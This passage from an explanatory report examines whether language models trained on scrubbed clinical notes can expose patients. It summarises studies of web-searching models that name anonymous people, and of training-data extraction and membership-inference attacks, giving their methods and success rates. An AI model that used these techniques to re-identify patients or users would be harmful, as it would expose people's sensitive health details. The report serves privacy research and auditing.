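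Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, measured how quickly permitted details narrow down who a patient could be. They were concerned with a doctor who describes a patient to a chatbot one fact at a time, but the same calculation applies to a note. They took 133,262 computer-generated patients and revealed up to 11 facts about each of 5,000 of them. The facts were decade of age, sex, race, ethnicity, marital status, two conditions, a medication, whether the patient had had a procedure, whether the patient had an allergy, and the year of the first visit. After each fact, they counted how many patients still matched.

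Knowing a patient's decade of age reduced the typical group of matching patients from 133,262 to about 13,700. It took a median of seven facts to narrow the group to fewer than five. By the end, 79.9% of the sampled patients were in groups smaller than five, and 64.6% were unique. When the researchers revealed the rarest facts first, four were typically enough to narrow the group to fewer than five.

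None of the 11 facts was a place, so coarser geography in the description would not have made anyone harder to single out. The result does depend on population size, however. The simulated population was about 1.6 times as large as that of Calder's three-digit area. In a state of seven million people, about fifty times as many people would share each combination, and most of the small groups would no longer be small. The figures show how distinctive permitted details can be in a population the size of a three-digit ZIP area. They do not measure how often someone could use those details to identify a person by name.

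### Naming people from unnamed text

A language model with web search may not need a patient list, because it can look for candidates online. Researchers have tested this on people who are not patients.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real identities. They removed the direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts and gave the summary to a model with web search. The model named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess at the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The team also tried to identify 33 scientists whose interviews the AI company Anthropic had published without names. The model named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those names to be right, though they could not be certain.

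These were fairly easy targets. Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link an account to their real name may not have been trying to stay anonymous, and that scientists' descriptions of their research can be traced to their published papers. They also note that matching is harder when there are more candidates or when the right person may not be among them.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so they knew the correct name for each interview. The best models identified the person in 47–48% of the interviews. Three models that anyone can download did so in 15–28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. When the six strongest models with web search marked a name as high-confidence, it was correct 89–97% of the time, so an attacker could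 discard most of the wrong guesses by keeping only those names.

Wen and Li also masked the names, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that models had been able to identify. At least one model still identified 85% of them. This is stronger evidence for inference than the borough predictions, because the models named individual people after the obvious clues were removed. The result may not carry over to patients, because everyone in the test had a public profile that the interviews drew on. The researchers could verify matches for only 43 (3.4%) of 1,250 real interviews from Anthropic's collection.

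Maier and colleagues found a similar contrast when they replaced a person's name with a placeholder and asked a language model to pick the name from ten candidates. The model was right 34% of the time for published court judgments, which it had probably seen in training, but only 12% of the time for the German discharge letters, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Most patients resemble the people in the discharge letters more than someone who answers questions on Reddit. The exceptions are patients whose illness or accident has left a public trace. Sweeney matched Washington newspaper stories to hospital stays using a program written for the task and a lot of manual searching. A model with web search could look for a news report of a school bus that slid off an icy road in western Massachusetts. If the local paper had named the driver, the three-digit ZIP code in Calder's record would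 do little to protect her.

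## What a trained model memorises of clinical text

All the attackers described so far could read the notes. An attacker with access only to a trained model depends on how much of the notes the model's parameters retained, which varies greatly between passages.

### How next-word training stores a passage

Suppose a model is being trained on Ruth Calder's scrubbed note and has reached "school bus driver, broken left". It already gives the next word, "wrist", a fair probability because thousands of other notes mention broken left wrists, so it needs little adjustment. A few words later, the note says "Has sarcoidosis". The model gives "sarcoidosis" a low probability because, based on general medical knowledge, diabetes or high blood pressure is more likely to follow "Has". The error for each word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true word, so a less likely word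 produces a larger error and a larger adjustment.

That adjustment associates "sarcoidosis" with the words before it, such as "bus", "ice" and "collarbone". If the association becomes strong enough, the model will produce the diagnosis when prompted with the same words. One exposure is rarely enough, because each adjustment is small and later notes change the same parameters in other directions.

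A modest increase in the probability of each token can make a model much more likely to reproduce a long passage word for word, because the chance of reproducing it is the product of those probabilities. A model that gives each of 30 tokens a probability of 0.9 will write the whole passage about 4% of the time. At 0.99 per token, it will do so about 74% of the time.

### What makes a passage more likely to stick

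*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition of extraction that most later work uses. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain a *k*-token string *p* followed directly by *s*, and the model, prompted with *p* and always picking the most likely next token, produces *s*. The prompt is real training text, so this is a test for auditors more than a realistic attack.

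They applied it to the GPT-Neo models, which had trained on an 825-gigabyte public collection of text. A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the test passages. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt. The sample deliberately over-represented text that appeared many times, so the trends are more informative than the percentages. To check that the completions came from memorisation rather than good prediction, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

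Longer prompts make memorised text easier to extract because they single out one passage. Many notes begin with a 61-year-old woman, but very few go on to mention a school bus and a broken collarbone. An attacker must already know those words to include them in a prompt, so extraction rates measured with long prompts apply to someone who already has much of the record.

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds that memorisation rises steadily with model size within a family, but the rate varies a lot between families. Size is therefore only a rough guide to memorisation when comparing models from different makers.

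It is hard to tell from natural text whether repetition causes memorisation, because passages that appear often may also be easy to predict. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inserting invented biographies into the training text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. When a biography appeared 16 times, an attacker who supplied the rest of it could get the 8-billion-parameter model to fill in a missing detail almost every time, but an attacker who supplied only the name did much worse.

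Memorisation was also weaker when the same number of copies appeared among 500 billion training tokens rather than 100 billion. Biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training had become harder to recover by the end, while those that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to recover than biographies spread throughout.

This is a problem for hospitals that continue pretraining a model on their own notes, because the model sees the clinical text last and the collection is fairly small. Hospitals may also make several passes over the notes, and each pass shows the model every note again, much as an extra copy would.

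### Copied-forward notes

Clinical records are unusually repetitive because doctors start many notes by copying an old one and editing it. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million notes about nearly 2 million patients of the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of all words were duplicated, and the share rose from 33.0% for notes written in 2015 to 54.2% for those written in 2020. Some of the duplication is template wording that different authors share, but the method also misses anything a doctor rephrased.

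*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from a single intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon, based on the record system's log of where each character came from. Copied text made up 42% of the text in trainee doctors' notes in 2017 and 56% in 2022. Senior doctors copied much less.

Copying repeats some facts more than others. Calder's crash might appear in her emergency note and a few follow-ups, while her sarcoidosis could appear in the history section of every note for the rest of her life. If 30 notes contain the same sentence and the hospital trains for three passes, the model processes that sentence 90 times. The repeated details are often long-term diagnoses, and a rare diagnosis is also a good quasi-identifier. Steinkamp and colleagues found more duplication in longer records, so people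 with chronic illnesses are probably more exposed than people who came in once.

Small edits between copies give little protection. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text, cites a finding by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye that near-duplicates add about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies. Wei and colleagues trained a model on biographies reworded at each repetition. At high repetition, an attacker with only a name extracted more from the larger version of this model than from the one trained on identical copies. A model trained on many wordings of a fact seems to store it more flexibly, and this could well apply to a diagnosis that several doctors describe in their own words.

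Copying also spreads mistakes. Grattan and colleagues checked 173 trainee notes and found errors in the copied text of 86% of them, most often a treatment or finding that the doctor had failed to mention. A model may therefore repeat a false or outdated statement from a patient's record.

### Three ways to measure memorisation

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses two of the three common kinds of measure. Its main test prompts the model with the beginning of a document and lets it write up to 500 tokens. The document counts as memorised if the output shares at least 30 consecutive tokens with the original, or 50 in a stricter version. Thirty tokens is about 22 words of ordinary English.

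Runs that long rarely match by accident, but the test misses short facts. A model that supplied the two words "has sarcoidosis" after Calder's name would have disclosed her diagnosis and scored zero. The test also counts stock phrases. When the Yale team examined 400 matches of 50 tokens from a collection of clinical guidelines, 192 were copies of standard disclaimers.

Looser measures score how similar the output is to the original. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings. These scores can catch a passage the model has reworded, but they are also high for any two texts of the same type, such as notes about two different women with broken wrists. Meditron-7B, a medical model trained on a collection of research articles, scored 0.670 for similarity of meaning when it continued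 them. An older general model that had not trained on them scored 0.660. That gap is too small to tell from the score whether a particular continuation came from memory.

In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Models usually make smaller errors on text they have trained on. A strong attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group's errors on the record are closer to the target model's. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, which here is the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a record from the training data than to one from outside it.

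Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out how well membership inference works. Against models that had made one pass over a suitably large body of web text, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. More passes made the attack stronger. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. With a different model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

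A membership attack requires the attacker to already have the record. If it succeeds, it reveals no text and doesn't show that anyone could extract the record. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that their attack rated most likely to be training data, of which 713 were. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each record and calculated how likely it was to write the next 50. For the most easily extracted of the 713, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing the passage. A hospital that tests only for extraction could therefore miss records that a membership attack would detect.

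The reliability of a membership attack also depends on what share of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose an attack flags 20% of training records and 1% of others. About 95% of its flags are correct if half the candidates are training records, but only about 17% are correct if one in a hundred is. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that a leading attack's flags became much less reliable under realistic proportions when the model had not overfitted its training data.

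### An early test that recovered little

For several years the main evidence on clinical models was reassuring. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, trained versions of BERT on MIMIC-III, a widely used collection of de-identified hospital notes. They first replaced the removed names with invented ones, to imitate a hospital that had not de-identified its notes. The resulting notes mentioned 27,906 patients by name.

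The researchers then gave the model a patient's name in a sentence with a blank for the condition, and ranked the possible conditions by how well each fitted. For diagnosis codes, the basic model reached an AUC of 0.614, while ignoring the name and ranking conditions by how common they were reached 0.926. Putting the patient's name into every sentence before training hardly helped (0.616). The researchers also could not tell which names had appeared in the training notes (AUC 0.508). The results were less clear when they had the model generate text. When a generated sentence contained both a patient's name and a condition, the patient had that condition 23.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% for a BERT that had not been trained on the notes. The researchers could not say whether the model had memorised these pairs or had only learned which conditions were common.

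Lehman and colleagues warned that larger models and models built to write text might leak more, and hospitals now use both. BERT learns by filling in blanks and is poor at writing whole passages, whereas current models are trained to do that. The models in the Yale study have 8 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as the standard BERT.

The tests have also changed, which probably matters as much as the change in models. Lehman and colleagues started from a patient's name, but only 0.3% of sentences in the notes gave a patient's surname, so the model had little chance to connect names with illnesses. Later studies usually start from part of the record, which makes it much easier to get a model to reveal what it memorised. Their higher figures therefore don't show that a name alone would now be enough to recover a patient's illnesses.

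### Ten thousand records at Yale

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, a general model, and Med-Llama-3, a version with further medical training, on the records of 10,000 patients admitted through Yale New Haven Health's emergency departments between 2014 and 2024. Each record contained the history of the patient's present illness, its date and some laboratory results, and the models learned to list the diagnoses. After fine-tuning, the first diagnosis Llama 3 listed was right for 54.8% of new patients, up from 48.6%.

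The team did not de-identify the records, because it wanted to see directly what a model would retain. The prompts were pieces of the same records. The table shows the share of records for which the output contained a 30-token match.

| Prompt length | Llama 3, untuned | Llama 3, fine-tuned | Med-Llama-3, untuned | Med-Llama-3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% | 0.00% | 4.63% |
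| 100 tokens | 0.08% | 3.89% | 0.06% | 7.53% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% | 1.03% | 22.27% |
| 300 tokens | 4.17% | 23.82% | 5.18% | 25.88% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% | 8.82% | 30.52% |

The untuned models had presumably never seen the records, but they still matched 7–9% of them from a 500-token prompt, probably by repeating phrases from the prompt or completing stock wording. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for about 21 percentage points of the highest figures.

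Even those 21 points may not all come from memorising particular patients' records. Fine-tuning also teaches a model how Yale's doctors phrase things, which would produce matches with any Yale record. Testing the fine-tuned models on records from patients outside the training set would separate the two effects, but the published ratios are for training records. The stricter test suggests that stock wording matters, since the fine-tuned models produced a 50-token match for fewer than 6% of records even with the longest prompt.

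Memorisation in Med-Llama-3 rose substantially by the third or fourth pass over the training data, while the model was still getting better at predicting records it had not trained on. Diagnostic accuracy peaked at the seventh pass. Three more passes raised the 30-token memorisation figure from 7.53% to 11.61% and lowered diagnostic accuracy. Stopping at the seventh pass would have avoided that increase, but not the memorisation that occurred while the model was still improving.

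The Yale team also ran a detection program over 10,000 outputs from the fine-tuned Llama 3 and checked each identifier it found against the patient's record. They confirmed 3,192 instances: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. There is no comparable count for the untuned model. The check, as described, would also accept an age copied from the prompt, so the number that came from memory may be considerably lower. Some of the names will belong to staff, as in the team's example of a doctor signing a report.

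Locations made up only 2.5% of the total. The study does not give the number of locations in the records, so this figure doesn't show how well the model memorised them. The share may be low because a history of present illness mentions few places. Still, nothing here suggests that a patient's home area is the detail such a model is most likely to reveal.

The researchers then read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the originals. They found 30 identifiers that the program had missed, but 23 of these were the patient's sex, which Safe Harbor allows. They also found 98 other sensitive details, including 19 mentions of alcohol, drug or similar histories. These details matter more for de-identified data, because scrubbing would have removed most of the names and dates but left nearly all of the drug histories, laboratory findings and medications.

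The same study also provides better evidence about de-identified text. Me-LLaMA, a medical model with 13 billion parameters, had trained on the de-identified MIMIC-III notes. With a 50-token prompt, it produced a 30-token match for 15.32% of the notes, compared with 0.10% for Llama 2, a smaller general model. Standard headings and placeholders may account for some of these matches, but de-identification did not stop the model from memorising stretches of the notes.

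The study's best-known figure, that up to 87% of memorised content survives further training, is for clinical guidelines, not patient notes. The team took Meditron-7B, which had trained on the guidelines, fine-tuned it on medical exam questions, and pooled every 50-token match from before and after. With 500-token prompts, 87% of the pool came from both versions of the model and 7% from the earlier version alone, so about 93% of what the earlier version could reproduce survived. With 50-token prompts, about 79% survived. The result may differ for patient notes, but a hospital shouldn't assume that later training on harmless material will erase them.

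The Yale figures could also be too low for a hospital that trains on all its records. The team used only each patient's most recent record, which left out most of the repetition that copying creates.

### Membership attacks on individual patients

An average can hide a serious risk to a few people. If an attack identified 1% of patients with certainty and did no better than a coin toss for the rest, its overall accuracy would be 50.5%, and an auditor might reasonably call the model safe.

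A team led by Moritz Knolle looked for such patients by attacking models trained on seven medical datasets, which included images, electrocardiograms and electronic health records (*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, *Nature*, June 2026). The attacks failed for a large proportion of the data but linked some patients to a model with nearly 100% certainty, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026).

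The attacker needs access to the model, the patient data in question and the means to train comparison models on similar data. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* describes the attack as comparing the target model's confidence in its answer for the patient with the confidence of a model that has never seen that patient's data.

Patients from groups with few members in the training data were the most exposed. The Russian technology journalist Antipov (2026), in *ИИ ставит диагнозы, а заодно сдаёт пациентов*, lists race, sex, type of insurance, the imaging procedure and certain diseases among the characteristics that mattered. He adds that anonymising the datasets did not help because the attacker already had all or part of the patient's medical data. Coarser geography would not help either if the attacker had a copy of the patient's electrocardiogram.

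Physics World describes the models as diagnostic classifiers, which sort data into categories such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, and reports that Knolle plans to study generative models next. The models were therefore probably not text-generating language models, and the success rates can't be applied to a model trained on notes. The case for checking patients one by one still applies to any model, but the averages that most language-model studies report are not enough to do this.

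Knolle's team also found that larger models put more patients at high risk. Hayes and colleagues found a similar steady trend in language models when the amount of training text stayed the same, but not when larger models were given proportionally more text. A hospital has a limited number of notes, so the result for a fixed amount of text is closer to its situation.

The harm from revealing that a patient's record was in a model's training data depends on which patients the developers included. Ben Glocker, an Imperial College London researcher on the study, told Ntumba, who reported on it for the college, that this may reveal little if the model was trained on a broad population. If a model was trained on all of Pocumtuck Valley Hospital's patients, someone who showed that Calder's record was in the training data would learn that she had been treated there. If it was trained only on patients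 from a sarcoidosis clinic, they would learn her diagnosis.

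## How linkage through a trained network differs from linkage through a table

To identify Governor Weld's hospital record, Latanya Sweeney chose columns that two tables shared, selected the rows that matched him, and found that only one did. She could then check that record against the newspapers. Someone with only a trained model needs a substitute for each of these steps, and most of the substitutes are worse.

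### What becomes of each step

| Step | With a table | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose details to match on | Read the column headings | Guess which details the model associates with the patient |
| Find matching records | Filter the rows | Supply some details and read what the model writes |
| Check that only one matches | Count the rows | No equivalent |
| Read the rest of the record | Look along the row | Read on, though the text may be invented or come from another note |
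| Confirm with an outside fact | Compare the fact with the row | Compare the fact with text that may be fiction |

Suppose Pocumtuck Valley Hospital has trained a model on Ruth Calder's scrubbed note and a million others. Someone with the file of notes could filter it for women born in 1963 in area 013 and either get the matching rows or learn that there are none. A model given the same details will usually write a note about a woman of 61 from western Massachusetts whether or not it trained on one, because it generates likely next words rather than searching records. If its developers have trained it to refuse such requests, a refusal is also no evidence of whether such a note was in the training data.

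The attacker can't count matching patients from the model's output. A hundred generated notes about women born in 1963 in area 013 could all describe one real patient, or no real patient at all. A sentence that recurs in them may be memorised from one patient's record, or it may be stock wording from thousands of notes.

In principle, an attacker could rebuild the list by running a membership test on every possible record. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, points out that this is practical only for tables whose columns have few possible values. Finding a text by blind search when it carries 64 bits of information is as hard as finding a random 64-bit cryptographic key, and a typical clinical note carries far more. Trying the most likely records first takes fewer tests, but it finds ordinary patients, who are harder to link than unusual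 ones.

Nothing in a passage that a model writes shows whether it is real, either. A membership test gives a score that an attacker can compare with a threshold. Domingo-Ferrer notes that reconstructed text has no such criterion unless the attacker already has the training data. Researchers can report how much a model memorised because they have that data. Even they have to be careful, because language models can write, word for word, text that was never in their training data, as Tonekaboni and colleagues warn in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*.

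A table keeps each record in its own row, but a model can splice several notes together. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Sasha Ronaghi and colleagues traced memorised passages back to their source notes and found that 28.7% of the unbroken passages joined pieces of two or more notes. They traced each passage only to the target patient's notes, so all the pieces came from the same patient. But nothing in the training process rules out joins between patients. In the same experiment, 45% of memorised passages also appeared in other patients' notes, and after any shared sentence the model could continue with someone else's history. An output could attach another woman's HIV diagnosis to Calder's bus crash, and a neighbour could not easily tell.

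Confirmation is the part of linkage that carries over best from a table to a trained network. If a neighbour mentions only the bus crash to the model, and the output includes a broken collarbone the neighbour already knew about, the output probably draws on a real note. But the neighbour faces a trade-off that an attacker with a table doesn't, because each fact added to the prompt makes the note easier to elicit but leaves one fewer fact to check it with.

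### How much an attacker must already know

Ronaghi and colleagues have the most direct evidence on which details work as a starting point. They continued pretraining Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes for 26,948 patients of 192 small family practices across 44 states. The notes ran from 2019 to 2025, averaged 14 per patient, and still contained names, dates and addresses. To study the people a leak would hurt most, the team chose only patients whose records included at least one of depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV or an abortion.

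They then gave the model different amounts of information about a patient, had it write a note, and checked whether the note disclosed the diagnosis. They removed anything from the prompt that gave away the diagnosis, such as a drug that treats it.

A model can guess from age and sex that someone is likely to have depression, so a correct diagnosis doesn't prove memorisation. The team therefore assembled 400 patients for each diagnosis, half of them from the training data. Roughly half of each group had the diagnosis, and the groups were similar in age, sex and number of notes. If the model did better on the patients it had trained on, the difference should reflect what it had retained about them.

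| What the attacker knows | Mean AUC, patients in the training data | Lead over similar patients outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, birth date, date of last visit, provider, practice location | 0.74 | 0.22 |

An attacker using public demographics did little better than guessing (an AUC of 0.5), whether or not the model had trained on the patient's notes. With the details on an appointment reminder, the AUC reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, but only 0.58 for depression. The AUC was higher than for patients outside the training data by 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV. The HIV comparison is less reliable because the mix of men and women with HIV differed noticeably between patients inside and outside the training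 data.

Copying also rose with the attacker's knowledge. When the prompt contained only demographics, an average of 4.8% of a generated note matched the patient's real notes. With appointment details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one matching run of 30 tokens, and those notes matched text from an average of 2.81 of the patient's real notes. So the date of one visit could lead the model to reproduce text from other visits. When the attacker also had the reason for the latest visit and the doctor's account of it, the average share of a generated note that matched rose to 85.6%. However, the mean AUC for recovering diagnoses fell slightly, to about 0.71, which is a good reason not to treat the amount of copied text as a measure of harm.

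Much of the text the model reproduced was harmless. When the prompt gave appointment details, 36% of the tokens that matched the patient's notes were template text, such as section headings and lists of symptoms the patient did not have. In the section that reviews symptoms by body system, the share was about 87.5%. Some memorised passages appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. The sections on the patient's history were mostly specific and revealing. Of the passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes, which fits the idea that copying notes forward strengthens memorisation.

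### How often the model gave a diagnosis away

The model revealed roughly a third of the HIV infections among 200 patients in the training data, even though its AUC for HIV was 0.82. The researchers calculated the AUC only from notes that indicated whether the patient had HIV, and only 62 of the 200 notes about these patients did. The published confidence interval implies that the model attributed HIV to about 31 patients, correctly each time, while about 91 of the 200 had it.

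The model was right 31 times out of 31, which is alarming for those patients but doesn't show that an attacker could trust the next such output. Nearly half of the patients in the test had HIV, compared with 0.9% of everyone in the training data. The model raised no false alarms among the roughly 109 patients without HIV, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%. At that rate, an attacker who tried patients at random would get about nine false disclosures for every true one. The actual rate may be much lower, but the sample is too small to tell.

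The scoring also needed a lot of correction. The team had GPT-5 judge whether each note disclosed the diagnosis, and a human reader agreed with it on 85% of a sample of 300. GPT-5 wrongly reported that the patient had the diagnosis in 19 of those notes, 15 times on the basis of symptoms alone. The researchers reread all 1,084 positive verdicts on the generated notes that were based only on symptoms, and reversed 890 of them. The published results use the corrected labels, so these errors are more a concern for anyone reusing the method than a reason to doubt the findings.

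### What happens to the best starting details after scrubbing

Safe Harbor removes most of the appointment details that worked so well. A scrubbed note has no patient name, exact birth date, exact visit date or practice address, though it might still have the provider's name. A model trained on scrubbed notes can't learn to associate Calder's sarcoidosis with a name and birth date that never appeared beside it, so an attacker who starts from her appointment reminder should do much worse against that model.

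The first row of the table could understate the risk for scrubbed notes, even though age, sex and occupation are what scrubbing leaves. Notes in this collection open with the visit date, provider and location, so the appointment details recreated the beginning of a real note, while the demographic details were presented as a description of the patient. Part of the jump from 0.59 to 0.74 may therefore come from resembling the training text rather than from the details themselves. If scrubbed notes all began with a birth year and a three-digit ZIP code, those coarse details would also match the beginning of a real note, though thousands of notes would share them.

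The demographic prompts also left out the most distinctive part of a note like Calder's, such as a bus sliding off an icy road. Ronaghi and colleagues acknowledge that occupation, geography, family relationships and a long medical history can make sensitive facts recoverable even after the explicit identifiers are removed, and they leave de-identified notes to future work. They also tested the model before any training as a chat assistant. That training might make it less willing to continue a note or more willing to answer questions about a patient.

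### A model trained on de-identified medical codes

One earlier study did use de-identified data, but not notes. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested EHRMamba2, a model trained on patients' sequences of codes for diagnoses, procedures, drugs and laboratory results from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records. The researchers prompted the model with parts of real patients' records, after removing codes directly related to the condition of interest, and generated hundreds of continuations for each.

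Age was the only demographic detail the model accepted as input. With age alone, the AUC was 0.55 for infectious disease, 0.60 for mental health conditions and 0.62 for substance abuse. The last two values could easily reflect how common those conditions are at different ages. No patient reached the team's threshold for concern, which was a sensitive diagnosis appearing in more than 30% of the continuations.

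An attacker who already had the first 50 codes of a record did better, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.75. With those codes, 202 patients passed the threshold for mental health, and 72% of them had a mental health diagnosis, compared with about 6% of all patients. Either a leak or competent diagnosis could produce this pattern. One flagged record included a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is an ordinary medical reason to predict HIV. Another patient was 48, had a history of falls, and had gone home soon after reaching the emergency department. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of that patient's continuations, which is harder to explain as diagnosis. The two explanations are difficult to separate without a matched group of patients outside the training data, like the one Ronaghi's team used.

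The researchers tried to separate memorization of one person from general patterns by changing only the patient's age in the prompt. A prediction that disappears after a small change in age probably depends on one remembered person, while one that holds for similar ages probably reflects a general pattern. In the two cases they describe in most detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions held. An auditor could test geography the same way, by swapping 013 for another three-digit area and checking whether a sensitive diagnosis disappears. This study could not do so because its model did not take location as an input.

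The study also found that the model's continuations closest to real records were short runs of common laboratory codes with normal values. The model produced rare codes, which an attacker would need to recognise somebody, less often than they occurred in the training data. A membership test on 10,000 records found no significant difference between those inside and outside the training data.

### The nearest test on clinical text

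Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025) came closer to Calder's situation in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*. They trained three BERT-family models on hospital discharge summaries. In one version of the experiment, they first replaced direct identifiers such as names, places and dates with the letter X. They then looked for words that appeared in only one patient's summaries. These words made up 60% of the distinct words in the collection but less than 3% of the running text, and half of the patients had more than 20 of them.

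If a model fills a blank with one of a patient's unique words, that is some evidence that it trained on that patient's summaries. The researchers used the number of unique words a model produced for each patient as a membership test. They set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of patients outside the training data. For the largest model, the test then flagged 27% of patients in the training data when direct identifiers had been removed, and 31% when they had been left in. For the two smaller models, the figures after removal were 15% and 8%, and for one of them removal made the test stronger. Deleting names and places therefore did little to hide who was in the training data.

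The 27% is the success rate of an auditor who, unlike an outsider, holds the training summaries and knows which words to look for. The models also made as many as 32 passes over a small collection, well past the point of overfitting, and a word that is unique among a few hundred patients may be common in a hospital. Some of these words will be misspellings. Nobody identified a patient by name. The experiment does establish that the unusual words left after scrubbing are enough for a model to retain a trace of particular patients.

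It doesn't show the effect of coarsening geography, because the researchers removed places altogether. No published study appears to have trained a language model on notes containing only coarsened geography and then tried to link its outputs to people. A hospital could do this by training the same model on four versions of its notes, with five-digit ZIP codes, three-digit ZIP codes, states and no places at all, and comparing what an attacker with the same outside knowledge could recover from each. It would have to check for places in the narrative of the notes as well as the header. When Li and colleagues read the Yale model's outputs, they found identifiers their detection program had missed, including a sentence about the street where a patient lived.

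### Why a model cannot reveal more than its training file

In the absence of a direct test, a general argument sets an upper limit. Call the original notes *D*, the scrubbed file *R* and the trained model *M*. The hospital makes *R* from *D*, and the training program reads only *R*:

> *D* → *R* → *M*

Anyone who has *R* could run the same training program and obtain a model like *M*. Whatever an attacker can learn about the patients from *M*, a person with *R* could therefore learn too, given enough computing power. In the notation of information theory, where *I*(*D*; *M*) is the amount of information that *M* carries about *D*,

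> *I*(*D*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*D*; *R*).

Training can lose information about Calder or make it harder to reach, but it can't restore the birthday that the hospital deleted.

A related property is immunity to post-processing. In *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025) define a privacy guarantee as having this property if it still holds after any further computation on the protected output. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change an algorithm's output, has this property.

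Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2025), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, observe that ordinary k-anonymity can be lost in later processing, which may leave some combination of quasi-identifiers in fewer than *k* records. They instead use probabilistic k-anonymity, which requires that an attacker who knows the method, whatever outside data they have, can link a person to the right record with a probability of at most 1/*k*. One way to achieve this is to shuffle the quasi-identifiers at random within groups of at least *k* similar records. Later processing can't undo the shuffle, so a model trained only on the shuffled records inherits the limit.

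Safe Harbor sets no such number that could carry over to a model. The argument guarantees only that the model reveals no more than the file, and a neighbour who has read about the bus crash could find Calder in the file within minutes. Domingo-Ferrer is right that releasing a model differs fundamentally from releasing its training data, and that European rules which treat the two as comparable overstate the typical risk. But comparing the model with the file is reassuring only to the extent that the file itself is safe.

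### Where the argument stops helping

The inequality concerns what one attacker could learn and doesn't account for the number of attackers. A hospital might give its scrubbed file to three research groups and put the model on a public web page. In *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni and colleagues add that open programming interfaces and downloadable parameters let people probe a model repeatedly, modify it and pass it on. Suppose each user has a thousandth of a file holder's chance of success, but a hundred thousand times as many people have access. The model could then be the riskier release if enough of them try.

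The argument also assumes that the model was trained only on the scrubbed file, which is almost never true now. Hospitals usually start from a general model already trained on a large part of the public web, *W*. The limit then becomes what someone could learn from *R* and *W* together, and *W* may include the local paper's story about a Greenfield bus driver named Ruth Calder. The model's parameters could then hold both halves of the match, the sarcoidosis from the scrubbed note and the name from the story.

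Nobody seems to have tested whether a model can link a scrubbed clinical note to a news story when both appeared only in its training data. Wen and Li's interviews showed that general models retain identifying facts about people with a public profile, but those models were given the interview as input. An attacker may not need the model to make this link, since someone who extracts Calder's note from the model can search for the story separately.

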